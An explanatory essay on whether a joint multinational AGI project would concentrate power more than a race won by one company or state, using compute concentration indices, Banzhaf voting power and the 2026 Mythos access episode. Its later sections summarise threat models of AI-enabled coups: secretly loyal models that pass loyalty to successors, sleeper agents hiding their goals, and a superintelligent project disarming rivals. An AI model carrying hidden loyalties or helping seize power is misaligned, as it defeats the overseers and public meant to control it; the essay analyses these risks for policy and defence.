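# Whether a Joint AGI Project Concentrates Power More Than a Race Won by One Company or State

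## What is being compared?

A joint AGI project is a proposed organisation through which several governments would jointly own and oversee the development of artificial general intelligence. Its members would also agree to stop frontier development (the training of the most capable AI models) outside the project. Papers proposing such a project have appeared since 2023, and the idea has precedents in nuclear policy and particle physics. Supporters hope it would end a dangerous race between companies and between states. Critics object that a developer without rivals would be the greatest concentration of power in history. Supporters reply that the race could end with one company or state holding the same power and answering to fewer people.

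Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful thinking work that people do, at least as well and as cheaply. The cost condition follows *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. This condition makes the definition stricter than what some people mean by AGI, since it excludes a system that matches a good lawyer but costs ten times the lawyer's fee.

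Superintelligence is AI far better than the best human experts in nearly every field. The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short, because AI that can do all thinking work can also do AI research, and better research yields better AI researchers. The period of very fast progress that might follow is called an intelligence explosion. Forethought imagines a year in which algorithmic efficiency, roughly the ability that developers get out of a fixed amount of computing, rises 100,000-fold. Nobody knows whether anything like this will happen. If it did, the first developer to go through it might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the size of that lead depends on how fast the progress is, how long it lasts and how well the developer can manage without outsiders. It also suggests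 that the first project could become a world government in practice.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model, so control over AI depends partly on who has the weights. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access over the internet, while others publish theirs, and these models are called "open-weight". A developer cannot undo publication, because copies stay on other people's machines. A thief who copies private weights does not need to repeat the training.

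### Four arrangements

In a joint project, the member governments fund an organisation that owns the weights and takes orders from a board on which they vote. The board could hire one or more existing companies to do the engineering, as Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan proposes. The organisation becomes a monopoly because its members promise to ban frontier training elsewhere. If a company in a member state wanted to carry on alone, its government would have to stop it.

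In a national project, one government takes the place of the board. That country's taxpayers pay for the project, the government owns the weights or directs the companies that own them, and the head of government gives orders through a ministry or a military command. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a version in which the government takes direct control of AGI development. One possible legal route is the Defense Production Act, a US law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The paper recommends detailed plans for emergencies including theft of the weights and "internal power grabs". *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an American project that races to build advanced AI and then takes unilateral control of AI development worldwide.

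A winning company gets its money from investors and customers and owns its model weights. Its chief executive gives the orders and answers to a board and the largest shareholders. On paper, AI companies already work this way, but the winner's lead is lasting, so customers and governments have no second supplier to turn to. Forethought warns that a chief executive in this position might outwit the board, collude with it or ignore it. But the company is also based in a state that has an army, and it has none of its own. Forethought expects the government to step in, which would turn the company into a national project that officials had set up in haste and without foreign partners.

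With competing projects, several developers of similar strength each raise their own money, keep their own model weights and follow their own managers, and none can give orders to the others. A customer whom one developer turns away can try the next, which helps dissidents but also people seeking to build bioweapons. Barnett and Scher call a world close to this one "Light-Touch". They have seen no credible account of how it would stay stable, because they expect governments to intervene once AI matters enough to armies and economies.

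### Against which alternative?

A government can found a national project, or a joint one if it finds partners. If it does neither, it gets competing projects, but it can't choose whether they keep competing or one company or foreign state wins. Much of the disagreement about joint projects arises because critics compare a joint project with continued competition, while supporters compare it with a race that somebody has won.

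If a dictator wins the race, one person decides what new orders the strongest AI receives. In a joint project, several governments have to vote first, which is a real improvement. But the joint project looks alarming compared with four independent companies, because a single vote determines what all the strongest AI does, and no outsider has a comparable system with which to resist.

Forethought says that whether a joint project is desirable "depends on what the realistic alternatives are". A joint project has an advantage over a project run by the United States alone because it limits any one country's power, which lowers the risk of a dictatorship that rests on AI. But its centralisation is a drawback if the alternative is regulated private companies, because it could lead to the concentration and abuse of power.

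Forethought also tries to quantify the gain over a dictator. Moving from one ruler to a coalition representing a hundred million people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude. Extending it from hundreds of millions of people to all eight billion adds only about one more. These figures are less impressive than they look, because they count the citizens represented rather than the small group who would vote on the board.

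The comparison therefore depends heavily on how likely a runaway winner is. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter version of the same proposal, says in a footnote that its author, the main proponent of a joint project, has grown more hesitant about the idea since first writing it. The author now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what its developers intend. The first reason bears directly on power, because slower progress would give rivals time to catch up, and a joint project would then have to be justified against continued competition.

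The comparison also involves risks other than concentrated power. Barnett and Scher rate the danger of "bad lock-in", such as a stable authoritarian regime over the whole world, as high for an American national project and middling for Light-Touch. They rate the danger of misuse by terrorists and other malicious actors as low for the national project and high for Light-Touch. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but they help explain why someone who fears concentrated power might still accept some of it.

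### Where the idea came from

The idea of putting a dangerous technology under international ownership goes back at least to the nuclear plans of 1946, which Guerreschi's *As States Charge Towards Superintelligence* presents as a model for AI. The other common model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European states have funded together since the 1950s. CERN is a more encouraging precedent but only a partial one, because it pools money and talent but has never had to forbid anyone else's experiments.

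Early AI proposals already included the ban on development outside the joint project. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed a multinational body as the only institution in the world allowed to build advanced AI. It set aside whether such a ban was politically feasible and what laws would enforce it. Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* later argued for merging the frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project, under the name "CERN for AI".

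The name "CERN for AI" now confusingly covers two different things. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has also called for a CERN for AI, and *Building CERN for AI*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, is a blueprint for one. It would bring talented researchers together, give them excellent equipment and freedom, and have them build AI that people can trust, while strengthening Europe's technology sector. A laboratory like that would add another AI developer, whereas Brundage's version would leave only one.

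Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) rejects both CERN and the Manhattan Project as the closest models, on the grounds that AGI is a general-purpose technology whose main uses will probably be commercial, not military or scientific. The series is one of the most concrete proposals in the field, but most of it is presented as work in progress, with no current plans to take it further.

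### The Manhattan Project analogy

In the United States, the usual comparison is with the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) collects these examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

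Gibbons does find one good use for the nuclear comparison. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and members of Congress have proposed laws to limit that authority. She argues that the heads of the frontier AI companies are also single individuals whose decisions could harm millions of people, and that the nuclear case shows why this should worry anyone. The parallel is loose, because the president has sole authority to launch by design, while a chief executive has a board, investors and regulators who can object, at least in principle. A nuclear weapon can also kill huge numbers of people within half an hour of the order, whereas a released model does its damage later, through the people who misuse it. Releasing a model gives the public a general capability that users can keep improving, and nuclear weapons have no equivalent.

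Other writers draw different lessons from the same history. *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025), in The National Interest, argues that talent and steady research funding were what mattered, and that China is now the country applying the lesson. An opinion piece at Common Dreams recalls that wartime secrecy suppressed atomic scientists' objections. In its account, the apparent need to build the bomb before Nazi Germany did justified their staying on, although that threat had largely passed before the work was done. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, argue that for AI, as for nuclear weapons, domestic governance is more urgent and should come before international frameworks.

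The remark about secrecy seems the most useful of these for judging who ends up with power, since a project that hides its work also hides it from the people who might stop an abuse. The analogy is weakest on the starting point, because no private firm was close to a bomb in 1942, and the American government built a new industry that it controlled from the start. A government that wants a national or joint AGI project today has to take over, merge or hire companies that already lead the field and have their own owners, staff and plans.

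### The field in December 2026

AI development is currently split among competing projects. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, have the strongest models. Chinese developers, whose best models are open-weight, are some months behind. None has built AGI in the sense defined above. No joint project exists, and recent government initiatives stop short of proposing one.

Most of these proposals concern rules. On 22 September the Dutch government published a call from the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). In the same week the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the UK would use its G20 presidency to broker a global AI agreement, according to Stanciuc's *Andy Burnham seeks global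 AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (2026). In October the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative for faster scientific discovery, wider access to computing for researchers and new ways of funding science, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Its name, "Super Intelligence", makes it sound closer to a joint AGI project than it is.

The companies' own plans would also keep them as separate developers. In July the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proposal for regulation. Constantin (2026), in *AI’s biggest rivals converge on AI regulation*, found that they agreed on independent testing and an American-led body but disagreed about the US government's role. By September the three companies were working on a self-regulatory body like the one that oversees American brokers, as AFP reported in Digital Journal's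 *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 1 December, according to Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026), OpenAI called for limits on how powerful superintelligence may become, and Anthropic asked that frontier development move at a pace safety measures can match.

The nearest thing to a joint project is the European Future AI Initiative, launched on 2 December by Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission. It pools public computing capacity and private investment in one research laboratory, according to the French presidency's communiqué *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over €1 billion and that work is due to start in the second quarter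 of 2027.

It is new for several governments to back one frontier laboratory, but the purpose is to reduce reliance on American and Chinese providers, which means adding a competitor. The budget is also modest for the task. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reported that private partners have promised €800 million over five years, an average of €160 million a year. CFG, citing estimates by the research group Epoch AI, expects that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models.

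## What does concentration of power mean here?

Frontier AI looks fairly dispersed if we count laboratories, because no single one dominates, but less so if we count the people who direct them. We can also count the people allowed to use the best models, and at times in 2026 that group has been very small.

These counts correspond to three dimensions of power: capability (who has the strongest AI), decision authority (who decides what it does), and access (who may use it). The same people may hold all three, but they need not. If a company beat its rivals and then published its model weights, it alone could build the strongest AI, but anyone with enough chips could run it. If a dictator commanded four equally strong laboratories, capability would be spread among them, but one person would still decide what their AI did.

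### Capability

There is no agreed scale for how strong one developer's AI is relative to another's, so computing power has to stand in for it. Competition authorities already have a suitable index: they square each firm's share of a market and add up the squares. In an example from the US Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index*, four firms have shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, which gives 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.26. (The department squares percentages, so it writes 2,600.)

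Concentration can be measured by squaring each developer's share of frontier computing power and adding the squares. A single project scores 1, and a field of four developers with equal shares scores 0.25. Squaring gives large shares more weight than a count of developers would, so a field of five scores 0.65 if one developer has 80 per cent and the other four have 5 per cent each.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five American developers used at the end of 2025, in units of one Nvidia H100 chip. OpenAI used about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta 1.00 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.62 million. Their shares of the total are about 28, 26, 19, 16 and 10 per cent. The squares of these shares add up to a score of 0.22, roughly what four or five equal developers would have. That is already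 above 0.18, the the level over which the Department of Justice calls a market highly concentrated. Merging all five into one project would still more than quadruple the score.

The result depends on which developers one includes. These five include no Chinese developers, and Epoch AI estimates that the leading American developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power. The result also depends on whether one counts the companies that use the chips or those that own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their chips, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. A chip owner that can decline to renew a lease has some power over what the developer renting from it builds, and shares of use don't measure that power.

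A more serious weakness is that the index can miss the situation that worries people. If one of four equal developers finds a way to get ten times as much out of its chips, it may pull far ahead, but the index stays at 0.25.

### Decision authority

A winning coalition is a set of members whose votes suffice to pass a decision. The smaller this coalition can be, the fewer members a would-be dictator has to win over. A blocking group is a set of members who can stop a decision by refusing to support it. If this group can be small, a few members can prevent an abuse, but they can also block a decision to stop one.

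Neither number shows how much power each member has. Political scientists often measure that with the Banzhaf index, named after John Banzhaf, an American lawyer who published "Weighted Voting Doesn't Work" in 1965 and analysed the US Electoral College in *One Man, 3.312 Votes* (1968). A member has a decisive vote in a winning coalition if the coalition would become a losing one when that member left. If member *i* has *d* decisive votes across all winning coalitions and all members together have *D*, the index of *i* is *d*/*D*. *Computing voting power in easy weighted voting games* (2008) defines this normalised version. Another version divides *d* by the number of ways the other members can vote.

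Suppose countries A, B and C have 50, 30 and 20 votes on a board, and a decision needs more than half of the 100. A can pass a decision with B, with C, or with both, but B and C can't pass one without A because together they have exactly 50 votes. A's vote is therefore decisive in all three winning coalitions. B's vote is decisive only when it votes with A alone, because A and C can win without B when all three vote yes. Likewise, C's vote is decisive only when it votes with A alone. A has three of the five decisive votes, or 60 per cent of the power, while B and C have 20 per cent each, even though B has more votes than C.

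If B then loses two votes to A, the weights become 52, 28 and 20. A can now pass anything alone, so it has all the power, although its share of the votes has barely changed. LibreTexts' *Weighted Voting* calls a member in A's position a dictator and the others dummies, meaning members whose votes never matter.

A small member can also have much more power than its share of the votes suggests. The Mathematics Democracy Institute gives the example of a parliament in which three parties have 49, 49 and 2 seats. Any two of them can form a majority, so the party with two seats has as much power as each of the large ones.

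| Votes of A, B and C | Needed to pass | Smallest winning coalition | Smallest blocking group | Power of A, B and C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50, 30, 20 | more than half | 2 members | 1 (A) | 60, 20, 20 |
| 52, 28, 20 | more than half | 1 member (A) | 1 (A) | 100, 0, 0 |
| 49, 49, 2 | more than half | 2 members | 2 (any two) | 33, 33, 33 |
| 52, 28, 20 | two-thirds | 2 members | 1 (A) | 60, 20, 20 |
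| 52, 28, 20 | three-quarters | 2 members | 1 (A or B) | 50, 50, 0 |

If A has 52 votes, requiring a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one gives B and C their influence back. A three-quarters rule gives B a veto but leaves C powerless, even though C has a fifth of the votes. So a founding treaty that requires larger majorities doesn't necessarily protect its smaller members.

Higher thresholds also make it harder for a board to do anything. One measure of a board's power to act is the share of possible combinations of members that have enough votes to pass a proposal. Three countries have eight such combinations, counting the empty one. With voting weights of 52, 28 and 20, the share falls from 4/8 under simple majority to 3/8 under a two-thirds rule, 2/8 under a three-quarters rule and 1/8 under unanimity. A higher threshold therefore helps block a proposal to put the AI at one government's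 disposal, but it also makes it harder to dismiss a director who has already done that.

The Banzhaf index assumes that all combinations of members are equally likely, as *Average Weights and Power in Weighted Voting Games* (2019) explains, but governments don't vote independently and at random. If C relies on A for its chips and always votes with it, A can pass whatever it likes on the 50-30-20 board, and its real power is 100 per cent, not 60. This is informal influence, which means power over an organisation's decisions that does not come from its voting rules. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi criticise such indices in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. The indices are still useful for checking a draft treaty because they identify members who would have no power even if everyone voted independently, but they can't show that the other members would have real power in practice.

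A vote also matters only for decisions that reach the board. Engineers who train the AI might give it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. That person or group could then have final control over what the AI does, even if the board followed all its rules.

### Access

Access has no comparable index, but one can ask how long a developer uses a model before outsiders can, who gets the full version, and on what terms. Anthropic documented most of this for Claude Mythos Preview, which makes it a good test case.

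According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), broad internal use of the model began on 24 February. In tests, the model found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic decided against a general release. On 7 April, six weeks after its own staff began using the model, it announced that selected organisations that maintain important software would get access, for cybersecurity only. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners, alongside more than 40 further organisations. The price was $25 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and $125 per million output tokens, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits.

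Anthropic did not decide alone how far to widen access to Mythos. In late April it wanted to add about 70 companies to the roughly 50 organisations that already had access, but the White House objected, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Officials cited security and reportedly also feared that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more users without hampering the government's own use. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reported that the National Security Agency was already a user. On 2 June, after weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet security requirements first.

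On 9 June, fifteen weeks after internal use of Mythos Preview began, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone could buy Claude Fable 5, in which separate AI systems screen each request and divert most questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The selected organisations got Claude Mythos 5, without the cybersecurity restrictions. Both versions had the same prices, $10 and $50 per million tokens, and users of both had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company had no clear timeline for opening the full version to more vetted users.

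Public access lasted three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and the company complied by disabling both versions for every customer. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials seemed worried about a way around the safeguards, and it disputed that the finding justified a recall. Two weeks later the Commerce Department cleared Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, in a letter that did not mention Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. It had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026).

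The two-tier arrangement is still in place. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only vetted security teams and life scientists can use the current version, at $8 and $40 per million tokens, while the public gets the same underlying model with safeguards.

All of this happened without a monopoly, since Anthropic had close rivals throughout and the index of computing shares showed no dominant developer. Even so, only about 50 organisations had official access to one of the strongest models in April, and by June a single government could cut off everyone's access to the next one. The restrictions had a serious purpose, because a model that can find flaws for a hospital to fix can also find them for a blackmailer to exploit. Competition also limited the restrictions, as Anthropic itself expected many other companies to have models of this class within six to twelve months.

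### Four chief executives or nine governments

Now imagine four companies with equal computing power, each under the complete control of one chief executive. The alternative is a joint project that nine governments run with one vote each, so that five votes pass a decision. (A real project might well give them unequal votes.)

Capability is more concentrated in the joint project, which scores 1, than among the companies, which score 0.25. Decision authority is more concentrated in the companies. In each company, the smallest winning coalition is one person, who has 100 per cent of the power. In the joint project, it is five of the nine governments, and each government has 11 per cent of the power.

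Power looks even more concentrated under the companies if we count the decision-makers needed to direct a given amount of AI. One chief executive can direct a quarter of frontier AI and four can direct all of it, whereas four governments can't direct any. But this count leaves out who could resist. If one chief executive uses a company's AI to help rig an election, others still control three-quarters of frontier capability. If five governments do the same, nobody outside the project has comparable AI, and the four that lost the vote have only their board seats. Five board members can also act together more easily than four business rivals, because a board exists to make joint decisions.

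Counting governments or companies can make either arrangement look less concentrated than it is. A government's vote may in practice be the decision of one president or prime minister, so nine governments may amount to nine people. And if all four companies are in the same country, its government may be able to give orders to all of them. The US government's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI in June suggest this is a realistic worry.

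Rival companies or a single project could either widen or restrict access to the best models. Rival companies have a commercial reason to sell, but each could keep its best model for selected customers, as Anthropic did. A single project could license its models to many firms that adapt them and compete for customers, as Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests, but without rivals it would have less reason to keep doing so.

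One arrangement is clearly more concentrated than another if it is at least as concentrated on every dimension and more concentrated on at least one. By this test, a winning company under a single chief executive is more concentrated than the four companies, unless it offers wider access than they did. The test can't rank the joint project under nine governments against the four companies under their chief executives, because the joint project concentrates capability more and decision authority less. Ranking them requires deciding how much each dimension counts.

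A crude calculation shows how much hangs on that choice. Leave access aside and score decision authority like capability, by squaring each member's share of the power and adding up. Each company then scores 1 and the joint project scores 9 × (1/9)², or about 0.11. If capability gets a weight of *w* and decision authority the rest, the totals are:

- four companies: 0.25*w* + 1 × (1 − *w*)
- joint project: 1 × *w* + 0.11 × (1 − *w*)

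The joint project is more concentrated than the companies if *w* is above about 0.54, and less concentrated if it is below. The exact figure means nothing, because a tenth of a point on one scale has no natural equivalent on the other. Adding the scores is also questionable, since it hardly matters whether one person runs a company that has only 1 per cent of frontier computing power. But two people who agree on every fact about these arrangements can still disagree about which is more concentrated.

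### What each side weights most

Critics of a single project give most weight to capability because they think concentrated capability would eventually undo dispersed authority. The best guess in Forethought's 2024 paper, which it called very uncertain, was that merging all Western AGI projects would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. The merged project would have more resources, and no competitor would have both the expertise and the incentive to expose its misconduct, which would also make secret loyalties easier to hide. The paper accepts that founders could write in checks and balances, but these would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so a project with enormous power could abandon them.

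The paper also objects that a merged project would be more closely tied to the US government, which is led by a single president. A board of nine governments would weaken that objection but would not bring back the competitors lost in the merger.

Supporters of a joint project give most weight to decision authority. They argue that if one developer is going to leave the rest behind anyway, it will hold nearly all the capability whatever governments do, but governments can still influence how many people must agree before anyone uses that capability. Forethought's paper concedes part of this, saying that merging matters less if power would concentrate significantly without it.

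Dario Amodei fits neither camp neatly. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he worries that AI will soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and he wants checks on both. He runs one of those companies, which is a reason to read his views on government power with some care. As one check on government authority, he proposes that anyone facing adverse government action, such as a regulator's lawsuit, should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's in that case.

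In *Locked Down*, an essay about growing state control of AI, Leicht fears that each security restriction will give the executive a little more power. Once an intelligence agency sees every new model first, it can delay a release without formally banning it. Leicht would accept more misuse in return for wider access, and wants to divide authority between intelligence and civilian agencies, between the president and Congress, and between the government and outside evaluators.

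A joint project could adopt both sets of ideas. But outside evaluators would need the project's permission to examine its models, and a citizen in a dispute with a member government would have to get equally capable AI from a project that the government helps run.

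## How much power would the winner of a race hold?

Supporters of a joint project assume that a race would have a winner, and that the winner would hold more power than any government ever has. Forethought's note on AGI and world government explains how that could happen. Its conclusions are tentative and assume that developers can solve alignment, since a project that can't control its AI gains no power from it.

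### From the first AGI to a world government

The first developer must decide whose instructions the AGI follows and which rules limit those instructions. Developers already write such rules in documents called constitutions or model specifications. But no document covers every case, so somebody must be able to interpret and amend it. Forethought thinks the most obvious solution is to give the project's governing board the final word. The board would then control the AGI and also later systems, because the AGI would build them.

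If AGI quickly produced superintelligence, the project would be far ahead of everyone else. In a scenario that Forethought admits is speculative, the project could automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, build up an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project would then be a world government in the sense that its board's decisions would determine what happens to the rest of the world. Nobody could force the board to give up this power, though it could choose to, for instance by publishing the model weights.

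How likely this is depends on the speed, duration and concentration of the progress. To illustrate the first two, suppose the leader is six months ahead of its closest rival, and reaching AGI makes a developer's research ten times as fast. If the fast period lasts at least six months, the leader will be five years' worth of ordinary progress ahead when the rival reaches AGI. If it lasts only two months, the lead peaks at two years' worth, then shrinks back to six months' worth after the rival has its own two fast months. The leader would have had about eight months to make its temporary advantage permanent.

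How concentrated power becomes depends on how far the project can get without outsiders. It can do software research on computers it already has, but to build a robot army it would need factories, metals and suppliers. Suppliers can refuse to sell to it, or can also sell to a rival. So a project might have the best AI and still depend on a foreign chip manufacturer.

*Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 20 November 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated AI development at Anthropic, along with similar but less alarming evidence from OpenAI. Some people expect AI that can train a more powerful successor by itself as early as next summer. This makes the speed condition more plausible, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will last. If two rivals speed up at the same time, neither gains much on the other.

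### Acting without other people's cooperation

Dominating the world requires a lead over every other country, but seizing power in one country may require much less. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how a very small group, or even one person, could stage a coup using AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development and hacking. Coups have always needed people to carry the guns and run the ministries, and the paper describes three risk factors that would let plotters manage with far fewer of them.

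One risk is AI that is openly loyal to a leader. In one of Forethought's scenarios, an army buys robots to replace its soldiers during tension with a rival power. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The head of state can then get the robots to carry out some illegal orders. Since everyone can see this loyalty, a parliament or a court could object before the army deploys the robots. Forethought worries that fear of falling behind the rival would rush the decision.

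A chief executive who has already replaced most of a company's engineers with obedient AI could tell it to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive. That generation could do the same to its successors, and the army might eventually buy one of them. No other human would need to know, so nobody could object until someone discovered the loyalty. A few compromised systems can be the source of an entire AI workforce. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide their true goals until they can act on them. Overseers might struggle to detect a secret loyalty if the company's technology is well ahead of their own. Officials or foreign spies could try the same thing, but Forethought sees the leaders of AI projects as the greatest danger because they control the training.

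Plotters with exclusive access to the best models could use them to design weapons, break into the army's existing robots or look for weaknesses in the constitution, without placing any AI in the government. Forethought calculates that by 2030 a single project might run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times as many hours as a person. This assumes AI that uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain, so the real number could be much lower. But even a thousandth of Forethought's figure would give the plotters a huge staff that wouldn't leak to journalists. The plotters might not need to defeat the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

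Exclusive access also makes the other two methods easier. A chief executive with the best AI researchers can better hide a secret loyalty, and a head of state can ask the AI which military systems would support a takeover.

Forethought recommends a different defence against each method. To guard against open loyalty, governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. Auditors should check models, training data and training code for secret loyalties. Developers should share their capabilities with several independent groups so that no small group has exclusive access. The advice about suppliers is hard to follow if there is only one project, and Forethought tells governments to avoid centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary.

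### A winning company and a winning state

Forethought considers a private company the least likely kind of project to become a world government. The company has no army, and its own government can monitor it and take it over once it looks too powerful.

No domestic institution has the same authority over a government. Courts and legislatures can restrain it, but they rely on other people to enforce their decisions. The remaining check is foreign states, which could threaten war or withhold equipment needed to make advanced chips until the winning state gave them access to the model weights. Forethought points out that a joint project would be harder to restrain this way, because its members could include the whole chip supply chain and fewer hostile states would be left outside.

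The US government can act against a company that refuses its demands. Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled the company a supply-chain risk. According to *When AI Labs Become Defense Contractors*, no American company had received that label before. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, thinks the wording was so broad that it can only have been an attempt to destroy the company.

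If so, it failed, since Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, as Hashim and colleagues reported. The Pentagon didn't have to wait for Anthropic to give in, because OpenAI agreed the same evening to put its models on the military's classified network. Boycotting a company that had already won the race would hurt the government more, since no other supplier would have comparable AI. The government would probably have to seize the company or accept its terms.

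A government can also move to seize the company too late. If the fast period lasts only months and the company keeps its best models for internal use, officials may not realise how far ahead it is. The government may also depend on the company's products. If its army already runs on AI that is secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, it can't safely order that army to occupy the company's offices. So Forethought's ranking is convincing only for a government that watches its AI companies closely and doesn't rely on one of them for its defence. The American government seems to be watching closely, given how quickly it intervened over Anthropic's models in June.

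If the seizure succeeds, the winning company becomes a national project. Forethought sees advantages in having a government in charge, because company law wasn't designed to govern political power, and even an obedient chief executive would answer mainly to large shareholders, who probably represent a small fraction of society. An elected government has a better claim to rule. But it would take over everything the company had built, including any secret loyalties in the models. The head of government would command both the strongest AI and the army, so nationalisation would change who holds the power and may well increase the total.

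### The 2026 argument over nationalisation

American politicians and commentators spent much of 2026 arguing about public ownership of AI companies, though mostly for economic reasons. In June Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock to a public fund. Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI draws on humanity's collective knowledge, so the public should profit from it as Norwegians and Alaskans do from their oil. The government would also get voting shares and equal representation on each company's board, so it could block harmful decisions. Fortune (2026) thought the plan unlikely to become law and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic weren't profitable.

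President Trump was also open to partial ownership, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, 2026). OpenAI reportedly offered the government a stake, while Anthropic and the White House had not discussed one, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

Other writers think half is too little. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for going further. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the companies without compensation. Ackerman sees this as a question of sovereignty, because a few rich men control what the article calls a weapon of mass destruction. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should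 Nationalize Them*, would wait until investors had given up on the two companies and then run them for the public good. (This is Nathan Sanders, a data scientist, not the senator.) Their plan would rescue failing companies, so it wouldn't stop one that was winning.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes both "hard" nationalisation, meaning outright ownership, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes. It expects officials to end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support, and it prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, warns that a government with a large stake would have a reason never to let the companies fail. *David Sacks Warns Govt AI Control Risks 'CCP-Style' System* (2026) reports that Sacks, who chairs Trump's council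 of science advisers, predicted censorship and surveillance. He said that public ownership would fuse companies with the state and could produce a "CCP-style social credit system", referring to the Chinese Communist Party.

How much a government stake in AI companies would concentrate power depends heavily on whether the government could only block decisions or could also give orders. Under Senator Sanders's plan, the government would have half the votes and half the board seats, so it could block a decision but would need private shareholders to pass one. In a company where one person now decides everything, the smallest group able to pass a decision would grow from one member to two, which would disperse authority within that company. The effect across the industry is less clear, because the same government would hold a veto in every large AI company, whereas today these companies have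 separate owners.

Full ownership would remove the private shareholders' veto, and the president might then be able to direct all the companies. Sacks's warning therefore applies better to Ackerman's proposal than to the senator's, which Sacks was criticising. The warning still has some relevance to the senator's plan, because officials could agree not to use a veto in return for favours such as access to users' data.

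### Could a democracy win and remain one?

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that an American victory in the race to superintelligence could end American democracy. People who want the United States to race usually say that a Chinese victory would mean the triumph of dictatorship. Katzke and Futerman use the racers' own assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. If an AI system can defeat China's armed forces, the few people who control it also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States, and democracy would depend on their goodwill.

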